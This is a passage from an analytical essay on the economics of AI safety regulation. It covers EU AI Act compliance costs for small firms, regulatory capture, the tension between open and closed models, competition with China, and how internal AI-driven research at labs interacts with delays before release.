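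Whether evidence requirements help large labs depends on whom those labs compete with. They compete with new labs that want to train rival models and with firms that build applications on top of models. Labs that keep their models closed also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These competitors face different rules and costs, so a rule that severely harms a start-up that makes hiring tools may not affect a new lab at all.

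### Who helps to write the rules

Large companies may also influence what the rules require. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. Regulators need technical advice, and the labs employ many of the people who can give it, so labs can shape rules by advising on them. If a lab recommends the tests it already runs and regulators require them, complying costs the lab almost nothing, while a new competitor has to build the tests from scratch.

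*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) describes a related worry that early rules will entrench existing companies and lock in today's technology. A rule written around one way of building models could make a better way harder to approve.

The labs' lobbying doesn't fit the simplest version of this argument. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. If safety rules reliably protected large labs, we would expect them to have welcomed it. But a company can oppose a law and still shape its details once it looks likely to pass. Support is equally hard to interpret, since a lab may want to burden its rivals or may think the rule is right.

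### What the AI Act would cost a small firm

Many of the figures in the European debate come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which CEPS helped to write for the Commission. The study estimated the cost of meeting five requirements for an AI application that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Cost per application |
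|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17 percent of the development cost. More than a quarter of it pays for human oversight, which makes a system safer but doesn't show that it is safe. Certification by an outside body would add €16,800 to €23,000.

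Renda and colleagues left out the cost of lawyers and consultants, partly because it depends on a company's size and in-house expertise. This omission is unfortunate for comparing small firms with large ones, because a large lab can ask its own lawyers whether the Act covers a product, while a ten-person firm has to hire a lawyer.

Certification may also cost more than they expected. Their lower estimate allowed €14,400 for 49 hours of an assessor's time, or about €294 an hour. BSI (2025), a British company that assesses products, lists a rate of €545 for each extra hour under the Act. At that rate, 49 hours would cost €26,705.

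Estimates of the cost to the whole economy depend more on the choice of assumptions than on any of these prices. CEPS objected to the assumptions behind the figure in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. On CEPS's own assumptions, Renda and colleagues' tables would give €1.0 billion to €2.4 billion for 2021 to 2025.

*The AI Act*, a 2022 Intellera study by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, modelled a small AI developer with 150 employees and revenue of about €23 million, and produced four very different estimates of the cost to the firm.

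| Method | Annual cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all revenue as spending on high-risk AI | €3.98 million | 17.3 percent |
| Treat only research and development that way | €611,000 | 2.7 percent |
| Add up software, compliance work and certification | €301,000 | 1.3 percent |
| The same, with help from public innovation hubs | €229,000 | 1.0 percent |

The top figure is not believable because it comes from dividing the firm's revenue by €170,000, which implies that 50 developers produce 135 high-risk applications a year. The second method uses research and development spending, which Pellegrino and colleagues assume to be 15 percent of revenue, and gives 20 applications. The third, which they consider more realistic, adds €146,400 for software subscriptions, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for certification. In the last row, publicly funded hubs do about €72,000 of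 the work, so taxpayers pay for it instead of the firm.

The third method also shows how much of the cost is fixed. Pellegrino and colleagues set compliance work at 4 percent of research and development, or 0.6 percent of revenue, so this part grows with the firm. If the other €163,200 stays the same for a firm of any size, the cost as a share of revenue *R* is

0.6% + €163,200 / *R*

This gives 8.8 percent for a firm with revenue of €2 million and 0.6 percent for one with €20 billion. The small firm's burden is about 15 times as heavy, compared with 10,000 times in the hiring-tools example. The true ratio could be far from both, because software suppliers may charge a small firm less, and most of a huge firm's research may have nothing to do with high-risk AI. But the fixed-cost argument is weaker if larger firms have more products to test.

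### Whether to count a quality management system

Under the Act, a firm that develops high-risk AI needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and changing its products. Renda and colleagues estimate that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller warned that a small or mid-sized firm could face costs of up to €400,000, and CEPS suspects that this figure is the sum of the €330,000 and the €71,400.

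ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to count the cost of a quality management system, because most companies making AI already have one. That may be true of most companies, but small ones may be exceptions. A maker of medical devices has had such a system for years, while a start-up whose first product ranks job applicants probably hasn't. If 90 percent of firms already had one and the rest paid up to €330,000 to set one up, the average cost across all firms would be at most €33,000, far less than a firm without one might pay.

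Mueller's figure has problems too. The press release applies it to a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system, but CEPS points out that only providers, the firms that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, need the quality system. A shop that buys a hiring tool doesn't need one. Most of the cost is also a one-time expense. Over five years, set-up and maintenance would cost at most €687,000, or about €137,000 a year. For the firm with €2 million in revenue, that is 7 percent, still a lot but much less than 20 percent.

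A firm can also share the system among its products. With ten products, the annual cost per product falls to about €14,000. This gives an established supplier an advantage over a start-up with one product, even if the start-up's product is better.

Pellegrino and colleagues include maintenance costs in their two lower estimates but leave out set-up costs. Adding set-up costs would raise the third estimate to between €494,000 and €631,000 in the first year, or 2.1 to 2.7 percent of revenue. They also leave out the cost of the Act's risk management system, which Renda and colleagues had not estimated because they finished their study before the Commission published its proposal.

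### A later start and lighter duties

Nobody can check these forecasts against experience yet, because the duties for high-risk systems haven't begun. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

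Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law postponing the deadline for high-risk uses appeared on 24 July 2026 and would take effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline. A small firm that had prepared on time had already spent its money, while a competitor that had counted on a delay could put off spending for another 16 months.

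Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A firm that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, so it doesn't have to work out for itself what evidence would be enough. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had finished one, on quality management systems. The Commission warned that the missing standards and late appointment of authorities risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs". Small firms probably benefit most from standards, since they can least afford a lawyer's opinion on each requirement.

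The amendments also reduce some of the work. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* lists simpler technical documentation, lighter quality management requirements and capped fines for smaller firms. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* says this flexibility now extends to "small mid-cap" companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines both groups using earlier Commission recommendations, which set limits of 250 and 750 employees, along with financial tests. The amendments also exempt some systems from the high-risk rules. Software in a product no longer counts as a safety component if it only adds convenience or improves performance, unless a failure could endanger someone.

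Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo is right about the delay, which leaves most of the burden in place. A firm that pays 10 percent a year for capital saves about €48,000 by putting off a €400,000 bill for 16 months. The lighter duties could matter more for small firms, but that depends on how much shorter the simplified documents turn out to be.

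### What happened under privacy law

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to measure its effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store and reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third, the main results that O'Keefe and Frazier cite. Launches of new apps also fell by half.

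The loss to consumers was so large because developers can't predict which apps will succeed. A rule that discourages thousands of unpromising apps will also stop a few that millions of people would have used.

The result applies best to small firms building AI applications in areas classed as high-risk under the Act, though it probably overstates the effect even there. Many apps earn almost nothing, so a small cost is enough to make their developers give up, whereas a firm selling a hiring tool has paying customers. GDPR also restricts what a company can do with data, so some developers would have had to change their product as well as document it. The study provides little evidence about new labs, which need far more money to start.

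In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from Google and Facebook gaining relative share.

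This happened because customers changed their behaviour, and it could happen with AI even if small firms could afford all the paperwork. A hospital that fears a fine may prefer a famous supplier to an unknown one with equally good evidence. The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Even a temporary loss of customers can bankrupt a start-up, so a market may permanently lose some firms even if concentration returns to its earlier level after seven months.

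American data on regulation in general suggest that small firms don't always bear the heaviest burden. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used records of employees' tasks to estimate how much of their time goes on regulation. The average was 1.34 percent of a firm's labour costs, a figure O'Keefe and Frazier cite. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones.

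One likely reason is that many rules exempt small firms, while large firms can spread a compliance department over more staff. Medium-sized firms get neither advantage. The study supports extending relief to companies with up to 750 employees, as the EU has now done. However, it covers only existing firms, so it leaves out those that never opened because of the rules. The average also includes many firms that face no rules as demanding as those for high-risk AI products.

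### Large labs against new labs

The three American state laws aimed at frontier models reserve most of their duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can train a powerful model without most of the paperwork. A lab that reaches that threshold faces new duties all at once, as Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic's results might suggest, but the added cost appears small. The highest cost estimate for an earlier draft of New York's law, about $840,000, is 0.17 percent of $500 million.

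Other thresholds depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. Such thresholds can come to cover smaller firms over time. O'Keefe and Frazier note that training with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2023 but that computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, the same training will cost $25 million in 2028. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering only models whose training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million. Newer proposals base the threshold on a company's total spending on AI, partly because some models now gain much of their ability from computing for longer when they answer a question.

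Training costs are a much bigger obstacle for a new lab than the cost of producing safety evidence. The Future Society's figures imply that a model trained with 10^26 operations needs about €2 billion of investment and €1.4 million of compliance work, including a second outside evaluation if the model fails the first. Investors willing to risk €2 billion won't be deterred by another €1.4 million.

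Delay could matter more than the expense of testing. A new lab with only one model earns nothing from it while evaluators work, whereas an established lab can keep selling its previous version. If regulators required months of testing before every release, the thresholds would need to exempt new labs from that requirement too. Current American laws require no such wait, so they probably do little to protect large labs from new competitors.

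### Labs against the firms that build on them

Application firms have less protection. The AI Act's high-risk rules have no revenue threshold, so a five-person company with a hiring tool has to comply, though with lighter duties than a large one. A lab that sells the company a general-purpose model has different duties and can leave much of the compliance work for the hiring tool to the company.

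A large lab could reduce this burden by testing its model once for basic faults and sharing the results with every firm that builds on it. Renda and colleagues expect a product's compliance cost to depend on whether its underlying AI system is already certified and whether the firm trains that system on new data.

The savings have a limit, because the lab can't test every use of its model. It may know how often the model makes arithmetic mistakes but not whether a particular hiring tool rejects too many older applicants. The application firm still has to test for that, and test again after an update. It also depends on the lab for documents it can't produce itself, which makes switching to another model more expensive.

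*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how safety rules could shift work onto application firms and even make products less safe. In the paper's model, a lab first invests in a technology's performance and safety. An application firm then improves the technology for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

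In a simplified version with invented numbers, each point of safety in the finished product brings in €1, because customers value safety, and the lab and the application firm split that equally. Adding *s* points costs the firm that adds them *s*²/20 euros. With no rule, each firm stops at 5 points, because a further point would cost it more than the 50 cents it earns.

| Minimum safety | Points the lab adds | Points the firm adds | Final safety | Lab earns | Firm earns |
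|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | €3.75 | €3.75 |
| 9 for the finished product only | 0 | 9 | 9 | €4.50 | €0.45 |
| 10 for the lab's model and 20 for the finished product | 10 | 10 | 20 | €5.00 | €5.00 |

In the middle row, the lab knows that the application firm must reach 9 points whatever the lab does, so it saves money by contributing nothing. The firm does all the work and stops at the legal minimum, which leaves the product less safe than it would have been with no rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 7.5 and 10 has this effect. If the minimum were so high that the application firm would rather quit, the lab would have to contribute again.

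Without a rule, both companies invest too little because each gets only half the revenue from its own effort. A rule that binds both lets each invest more without worrying that the other will take advantage, so both earn more in the bottom row. Laufer and colleagues prove that harmful minimums exist in a broad class of such models, but never when the rule applies only to the lab.

The model concerns investment in safety rather than the cost of evidence, but the same incentive applies to testing. If only application firms must prove that a product is safe, a lab has less reason to test its model thoroughly before selling it. Competition between labs would weaken this effect, because application firms could buy from a lab that did more testing. A small firm with few models to choose from has the least power to demand thorough testing.

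Existing laws only partly resemble the safer arrangement in the bottom row. The EU and some American states now regulate labs as well as the firms that use their models. But the American frontier laws cover catastrophic risks, while Colorado's law covers decisions about individuals, so a lab can meet its own duties without helping a customer show that a hiring tool is accurate.

### Closed models against open ones

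Evidence requirements could also push application firms towards closed models. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that those working on high-risk systems struggle to get the compliance information they need, particularly with open-source models. The developer of a free model may not know who uses it and earns nothing from answering users' questions, whereas a lab that sells access to a closed model has paying customers who can ask for documents.

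The AI Act adds to this problem through an exemption meant to help open-source developers. Most of them do not have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must give to firms building on their models. This makes an open model cheaper to release but can make it more expensive to use in a high-risk product. Suppose a closed model costs a firm €20,000 a year more than an open one but comes with evidence the firm would otherwise spend €50,000 to produce. The firm saves money by choosing the closed model unless it expects to use it for more than two and a half years.

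Open models are easier to test because anyone can examine them without asking the developer for access. A university or a group of hospitals could test one and publish the results. A firm that uses an open model can also keep it unchanged for years, so its evidence doesn't become obsolete whenever a lab updates its service. But once the firm retrains the model, published tests of the original may no longer apply. Laufer and colleagues cite research showing that retraining can weaken a model's safety, especially when its weights are open.

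These effects work in opposite directions, and the difficulties that firms report are weak evidence of the size of either effect. But those difficulties do suggest that paying once for documents that many small firms need would be a cheaper remedy than exempting open models.

### If AI does the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, but they agree that AI will make complying with it cheaper. They expect AI agents to run safety evaluations, look for weaknesses in other models, draft transparency reports and track changes in the law. If a small firm can buy this work at the same low price as a large lab, the fixed cost falls for both and the small firm gains more.

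One proposal is to use "automatability triggers". Legislators would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI tools could do most of the compliance work and had reduced its cost below a set level. This would lower the risk of burdening start-ups before those tools are available.

In Renda and colleagues' figures, €10,977 of the €29,277 cost for one application is for employees' time on tasks such as checking data and filling in forms. As a rough estimate, if AI did nine tenths of that work at almost no cost, the total would fall by about a third, to €19,400. Most of the rest pays for additional staff and security testing. AI could do some of that work too, though a requirement for human oversight limits how much a firm can automate.

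The legal scholar Paul Ohm expects compliance costs to fall close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain, and they are probably right, at least for high-stakes uses. A trial that follows patients for a year takes a year even if AI writes the report quickly. Regulators would also face a longer queue if they kept reading files at the old speed, so O'Keefe and Frazier want them to automate some of their own work. A polished safety file is also weaker evidence when any firm can produce one in an afternoon, so reviewers may have to repeat more of the tests themselves.

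A trigger could also leave a rule inactive when people most need it, if AI becomes dangerous in some use before it becomes good at checking that use. Somebody would have to decide when the tools were good enough, and the affected companies would have a reason to say they weren't.

The EU recently considered a similar idea. The Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act would have made the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards and other support were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates. Firms can plan around those dates, but if the standards are late again, small firms will have to comply without the help the postponement was meant to give them.

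## Whether a delay of this size would change the outcome

FDA review delays the first sale of a typical AI medical device by four or five months. At a bank, validating a credit model may add several months or none, depending on what else the bank has to finish first. Delays like these cost companies money and can hurt patients who would have benefited from the product, but they put a country behind its rivals only if those rivals wait less.

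### Why spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to make breakthroughs first, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread new technology through its economy. He argues that diffusion capacity is often the better guide to long-term growth. For example, analysts who looked mainly at Soviet inventions after the Second World War overestimated the Soviet Union. A country can also grow by using other countries' ideas. By one estimate Ding cites, 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

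Ding sorted the indicators in a 2020 index of national innovation into two groups, innovation and diffusion. China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese share. Ding concludes that China is less able to exploit AI than its research suggests, and that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

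The figures predate ChatGPT, and an average of rankings treats every indicator as equally important. Ding also acknowledges that China has spread some technologies very quickly, including mobile payments. The larger difficulty is that Ding's premise can support the opposite advice. If growth depends on diffusion, rules that slow AI adoption by hospitals and banks matter more than rules that slow labs, and Alexander's low estimate of the labs' costs leaves out most of the costs that matter. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, written at about the same time, also treats diffusion as decisive, but warns that the West may fall behind unless its regulators match Beijing's "unexpectedly light regulatory touch".

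### What Chinese companies have to show

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, made a stronger version of this claim in 2026. Its *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* argues that Western firms are losing engineers' time to compliance while their Chinese competitors face "no comparable burden at home".

ITIF's main example is Meta, which spent 590,000 engineering hours on the EU's Digital Markets Act. That equals 355 engineers working for a year, or less than half a percent of the roughly 80,000 employees Krishnan gives for the company. More importantly, the Digital Markets Act is a competition law and does not require companies to show that an AI system is safe. ITIF also counts fines under GDPR, which concern privacy. Its evidence therefore covers much of the cost of European regulation but very little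 of the cost of demonstrating safety. The EU's AI Act does require safety evidence, but it applies to anyone selling in Europe, so a Chinese company selling a hiring tool there would need the same evidence as an American one.

Chinese companies also have to satisfy regulators at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the rules for generative AI that China issued in July 2023. An earlier draft would have required every service to get a licence in advance and to produce accurate output, which no chatbot could have guaranteed. Regulators dropped both requirements but kept algorithm filings, in which a company registers how its system works, along with security assessments and a duty to respect "core socialist values". Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who calls the rules "strategically lenient" because they avoid holding back Chinese firms in the global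 race.

Much of this evidence concerns forbidden political content, so it would do little to help a patient judge whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. Producing it still takes staff and time. The American frontier laws have no comparable step before release, so a Chinese company launching a public chatbot may well face the heavier requirement. Ding lists political limits on speech among the reasons Chinese labs trailed in 2023. A reader objected to ChinaTalk's description of the rules as light, having heard that content requirements were "somewhat stifling".

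The Chinese rules apply to products for the public, so they don't cover a factory that uses a model internally. A proper test of ITIF's claim would need figures for how long Chinese and American firms wait in each sector, including medicine and lending, which ITIF doesn't give.

### From a year to 2.4 months

Suppose a fifth of AI's economic gains come from sectors that demand safety evidence, and producing it delays deployment there by a year more than in a rival country. If nothing delays the other four fifths, the average delay relative to the rival is

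0.2 × 12 months = 2.4 months

More generally, one multiplies each sector's share of the gains by the difference between the two countries' delays, then adds the results. The table uses invented figures to show how the answer changes.

| Share of gains in sectors that demand evidence | Delay at home | Delay in the rival country | Average relative delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 12 months | None | 2.4 months |
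| 20 percent | 18 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 20 percent | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| 20 percent | 36 months | None | 7.2 months |
| 50 percent | 12 months | None | 6 months |

If AI would otherwise raise output by 1 percent a year, a 2.4-month delay leaves output about 0.2 percent lower than it would have been. The gap stays the same as long as every product arrives equally late, but it grows if waiting for one version also delays work on the next. If companies in the rival country replace a product every 12 months and companies at home every 14, then after seven years the rival's companies will be on their seventh new version and the home country's on their sixth. Plans that let a developer make agreed updates without a new review therefore matter more in a long contest than a somewhat shorter first review.

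A year is also a generous assumption, since it excludes any time when other work would have held up deployment anyway.

### When the average misleads

Averaging delays across sectors makes sense if progress in some sectors can make up for a month lost in another, but not if one use of AI decides the contest. If safety evidence held up a military tool for finding weaknesses in a rival's computer networks by a year, the country would be a year behind in that use, and faster adoption in retail would not help. Ding says that the diffusion argument applies mainly to economic growth, and that being first may deserve more weight in judging military power. But an army that is first to own a new system may still be slow to spread it through its branches.

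The rules for hospitals and banks don't apply to such a tool, however. The armed forces set their own standards, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lowering those standards to win a race could leave the United States weaker. AI that performs badly can lead commanders into mistakes, and an enemy can exploit its flaws. Khlaaf and Myers West do not estimate how often this would happen, but they are right to consider reliability as well as speed, because deploying a targeting system a year early does not put a military a year ahead if an enemy can easily fool it.

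Even a real lead may not last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, which amounts to halving every six months. If that continued, most of any advantage from skipping safety evidence would disappear within a year or so. But if a short lead were enough to win, the contest could be over by then. The comparison also excludes unreleased models.

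AI research is another use that could outweigh the average, because a model that is good at research helps build its successor. Labs can use their own models this way without approval from a regulator or a customer.

### Switching to Chinese models

Buyers can respond to delay or high prices by choosing another country's model. ITIF cites a RAND study that found Chinese language models' share of the global market rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model in January 2025. The arrival of a cheap new model that performed well is enough to explain this rise. Regulation explains it poorly, because no rule changed enough in two months to quadruple a market share, and the largest gains were in developing countries rather than in Europe, whose laws ITIF criticises most.

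American firms have been adopting Chinese open-weight models too, and the obvious attraction is price. Suppose a firm can pay $100,000 a year for an American model or $20,000 to run a Chinese one. If the American lab raised its price by 2 percent to cover the cost of safety requirements, the firm would pay $102,000. A firm that switched at that price would almost certainly have switched at $100,000.

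Switching models also doesn't free a firm from its own legal duties. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants in Colorado has to tell them so, whichever model it uses. But a long wait before release could change buyers' behaviour much more than a small price increase would. If American labs had to hold back each model for five months of testing while a Chinese lab released something similar, some customers would leave, and those who rebuilt their software around the Chinese model might not return.

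Whether American companies' use of Chinese models harms the United States depends on the measure. On Ding's account, an American manufacturer that becomes more productive with a Chinese model is a success for AI diffusion in the United States. But American labs lose revenue that helps fund their research, and the model may have weaknesses that the manufacturer has no way of finding.

### Labs use their models first

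Most safety requirements apply when a lab releases a model or a customer starts using it. By then the lab's staff may have been using it for months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since programmers elsewhere have used AI to write far more code without releasing proportionately more software.

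METR, one of the nonprofits whose budgets Alexander used in his estimate, tried to measure progress more directly. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they studied internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

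The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| How METR measured the change | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or because other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

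METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

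Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So publishing evidence about risk can put a developer at a strategic disadvantage, even if the evidence took little effort to produce.

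### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling a lab's progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

A model improves because the lab trains it with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, total progress doubles only when better methods arrive three times as fast:

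0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work. Tripling the rate would require nine times the work. Cotra widens this to a range of four to nine times because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up is due to AI. As the easiest discoveries run out, researchers need more help to keep the same pace, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

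The agreement is interesting, but both numbers are uncertain. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra's result depends heavily on how easily extra research work can substitute for experiments. If experiments matter more than the model assumes, even a tenfold speed-up would add less.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

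Both statements could be true. If each new discovery is harder than the last, a lab may need a lot of help from AI just to keep progressing at its usual rate. The labs may also differ in how they use AI or measure progress. METR has published this kind of estimate for Anthropic, so it would be premature to assume every large lab is moving twice as fast.

### Slower release and the gap it leaves

Suppose regulators required more testing before release but left labs free to use their models internally. The public would wait longer for new models while research inside the labs continued. The faster that research went, the further the public would fall behind the labs during a delay of the same length. The table gives this gap in months of progress at the old pace.

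| Time between internal use and release | Old pace | 1.4 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.4 months | 11.4 months |

The gap already exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

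Current safety requirements probably explain little of this gap. Outside evaluators have had as little as a week with a model before release, and labs also have commercial reasons to hold models back. Even if labs released every model immediately, outsiders would still be at a disadvantage because they have less computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a forecaster's rough guess that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary user.

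Longer testing could still hurt some outsiders. Universities studying a model's dangers, firms building on it and rival labs hoping to learn from it would all have to wait. A large lab would lose too, because it needs sales to pay for computing power and customers to show it where the model fails. These losses would limit how far it could pull ahead by working in private. If all large labs faced the same delay, their ranking would stay much the same.

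If the worry is what happens inside the labs, asking for evidence about internal use would make more sense. METR's assessment shows that gathering this evidence need not delay anything. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Anthropic's staff also spent time on it, but the company did not have to stop using its models.

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of using AI to do its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A review tied to the next public release could have come too late to give much warning.

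### Time to learn about harms

Delay may still be worthwhile if people learn something while they wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models when an economy should adopt a technology that promises faster growth but might prove disastrous.

In the model, each sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one. The new technology may have harmful uses that are not yet known. If they become known, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

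Before any disaster, a sector should switch only if

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if it cannot switch back

Here *μ* is the probability that the technology would eventually cause a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and more sectors can safely switch. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first.

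Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives and an even chance of getting stuck with the new technology. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come.

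These long periods depend on the model's assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters would gain almost nothing. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. The assumed damages are also large, at one to five times a sector's whole output. When damages are small, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt faster.

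The model supports delays of a few months less strongly than its headline result suggests. The odds of a disaster are multiplied by *e*^(−*λt*) after *t* years without one. The table starts from a 20 percent chance of disaster and compares Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption with a danger that would become apparent much sooner.

| Time without a disaster | Remaining probability if it would take 20 years on average | If it would take 2 years |
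|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months | 19.8 percent | 18.4 percent |
| 1 year | 19.2 percent | 13.2 percent |
| 5 years | 16.3 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 20 years | 8.4 percent | Almost zero |

On their assumption, society learns almost nothing by waiting a year. The delay is worthwhile for harms that appear quickly, though a good trial may find those sooner.

### Learning by use

The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate however few sectors have adopted the technology. This assumption fits dangers that researchers can discover in a laboratory better than it fits Epic's sepsis tool, whose poor performance researchers discovered by studying it in a hospital that used it. If people learn about a harm mainly from use, delaying use also delays learning about the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise this and suggest that trying a technology in a few sectors first might be better.

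Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for regulation doesn't depend on the exact speed of adoption. A firm that pays for only part of the damage it might cause will adopt AI too soon. The wrong firms may also adopt first. For example, AI that floods social media with false stories could be profitable for the platforms and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on using AI would slow adoption everywhere but leave the order unchanged. They therefore propose keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date while letting other sectors choose when to adopt it.

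The EU's high-risk category resembles this proposal, as they note. But a company can meet a demand for evidence once its own product passes the tests, even if society has learned nothing about wider harms. For instance, a hiring tool might be accurate and unbiased and still contribute to mass unemployment.

### What else the delay postpones

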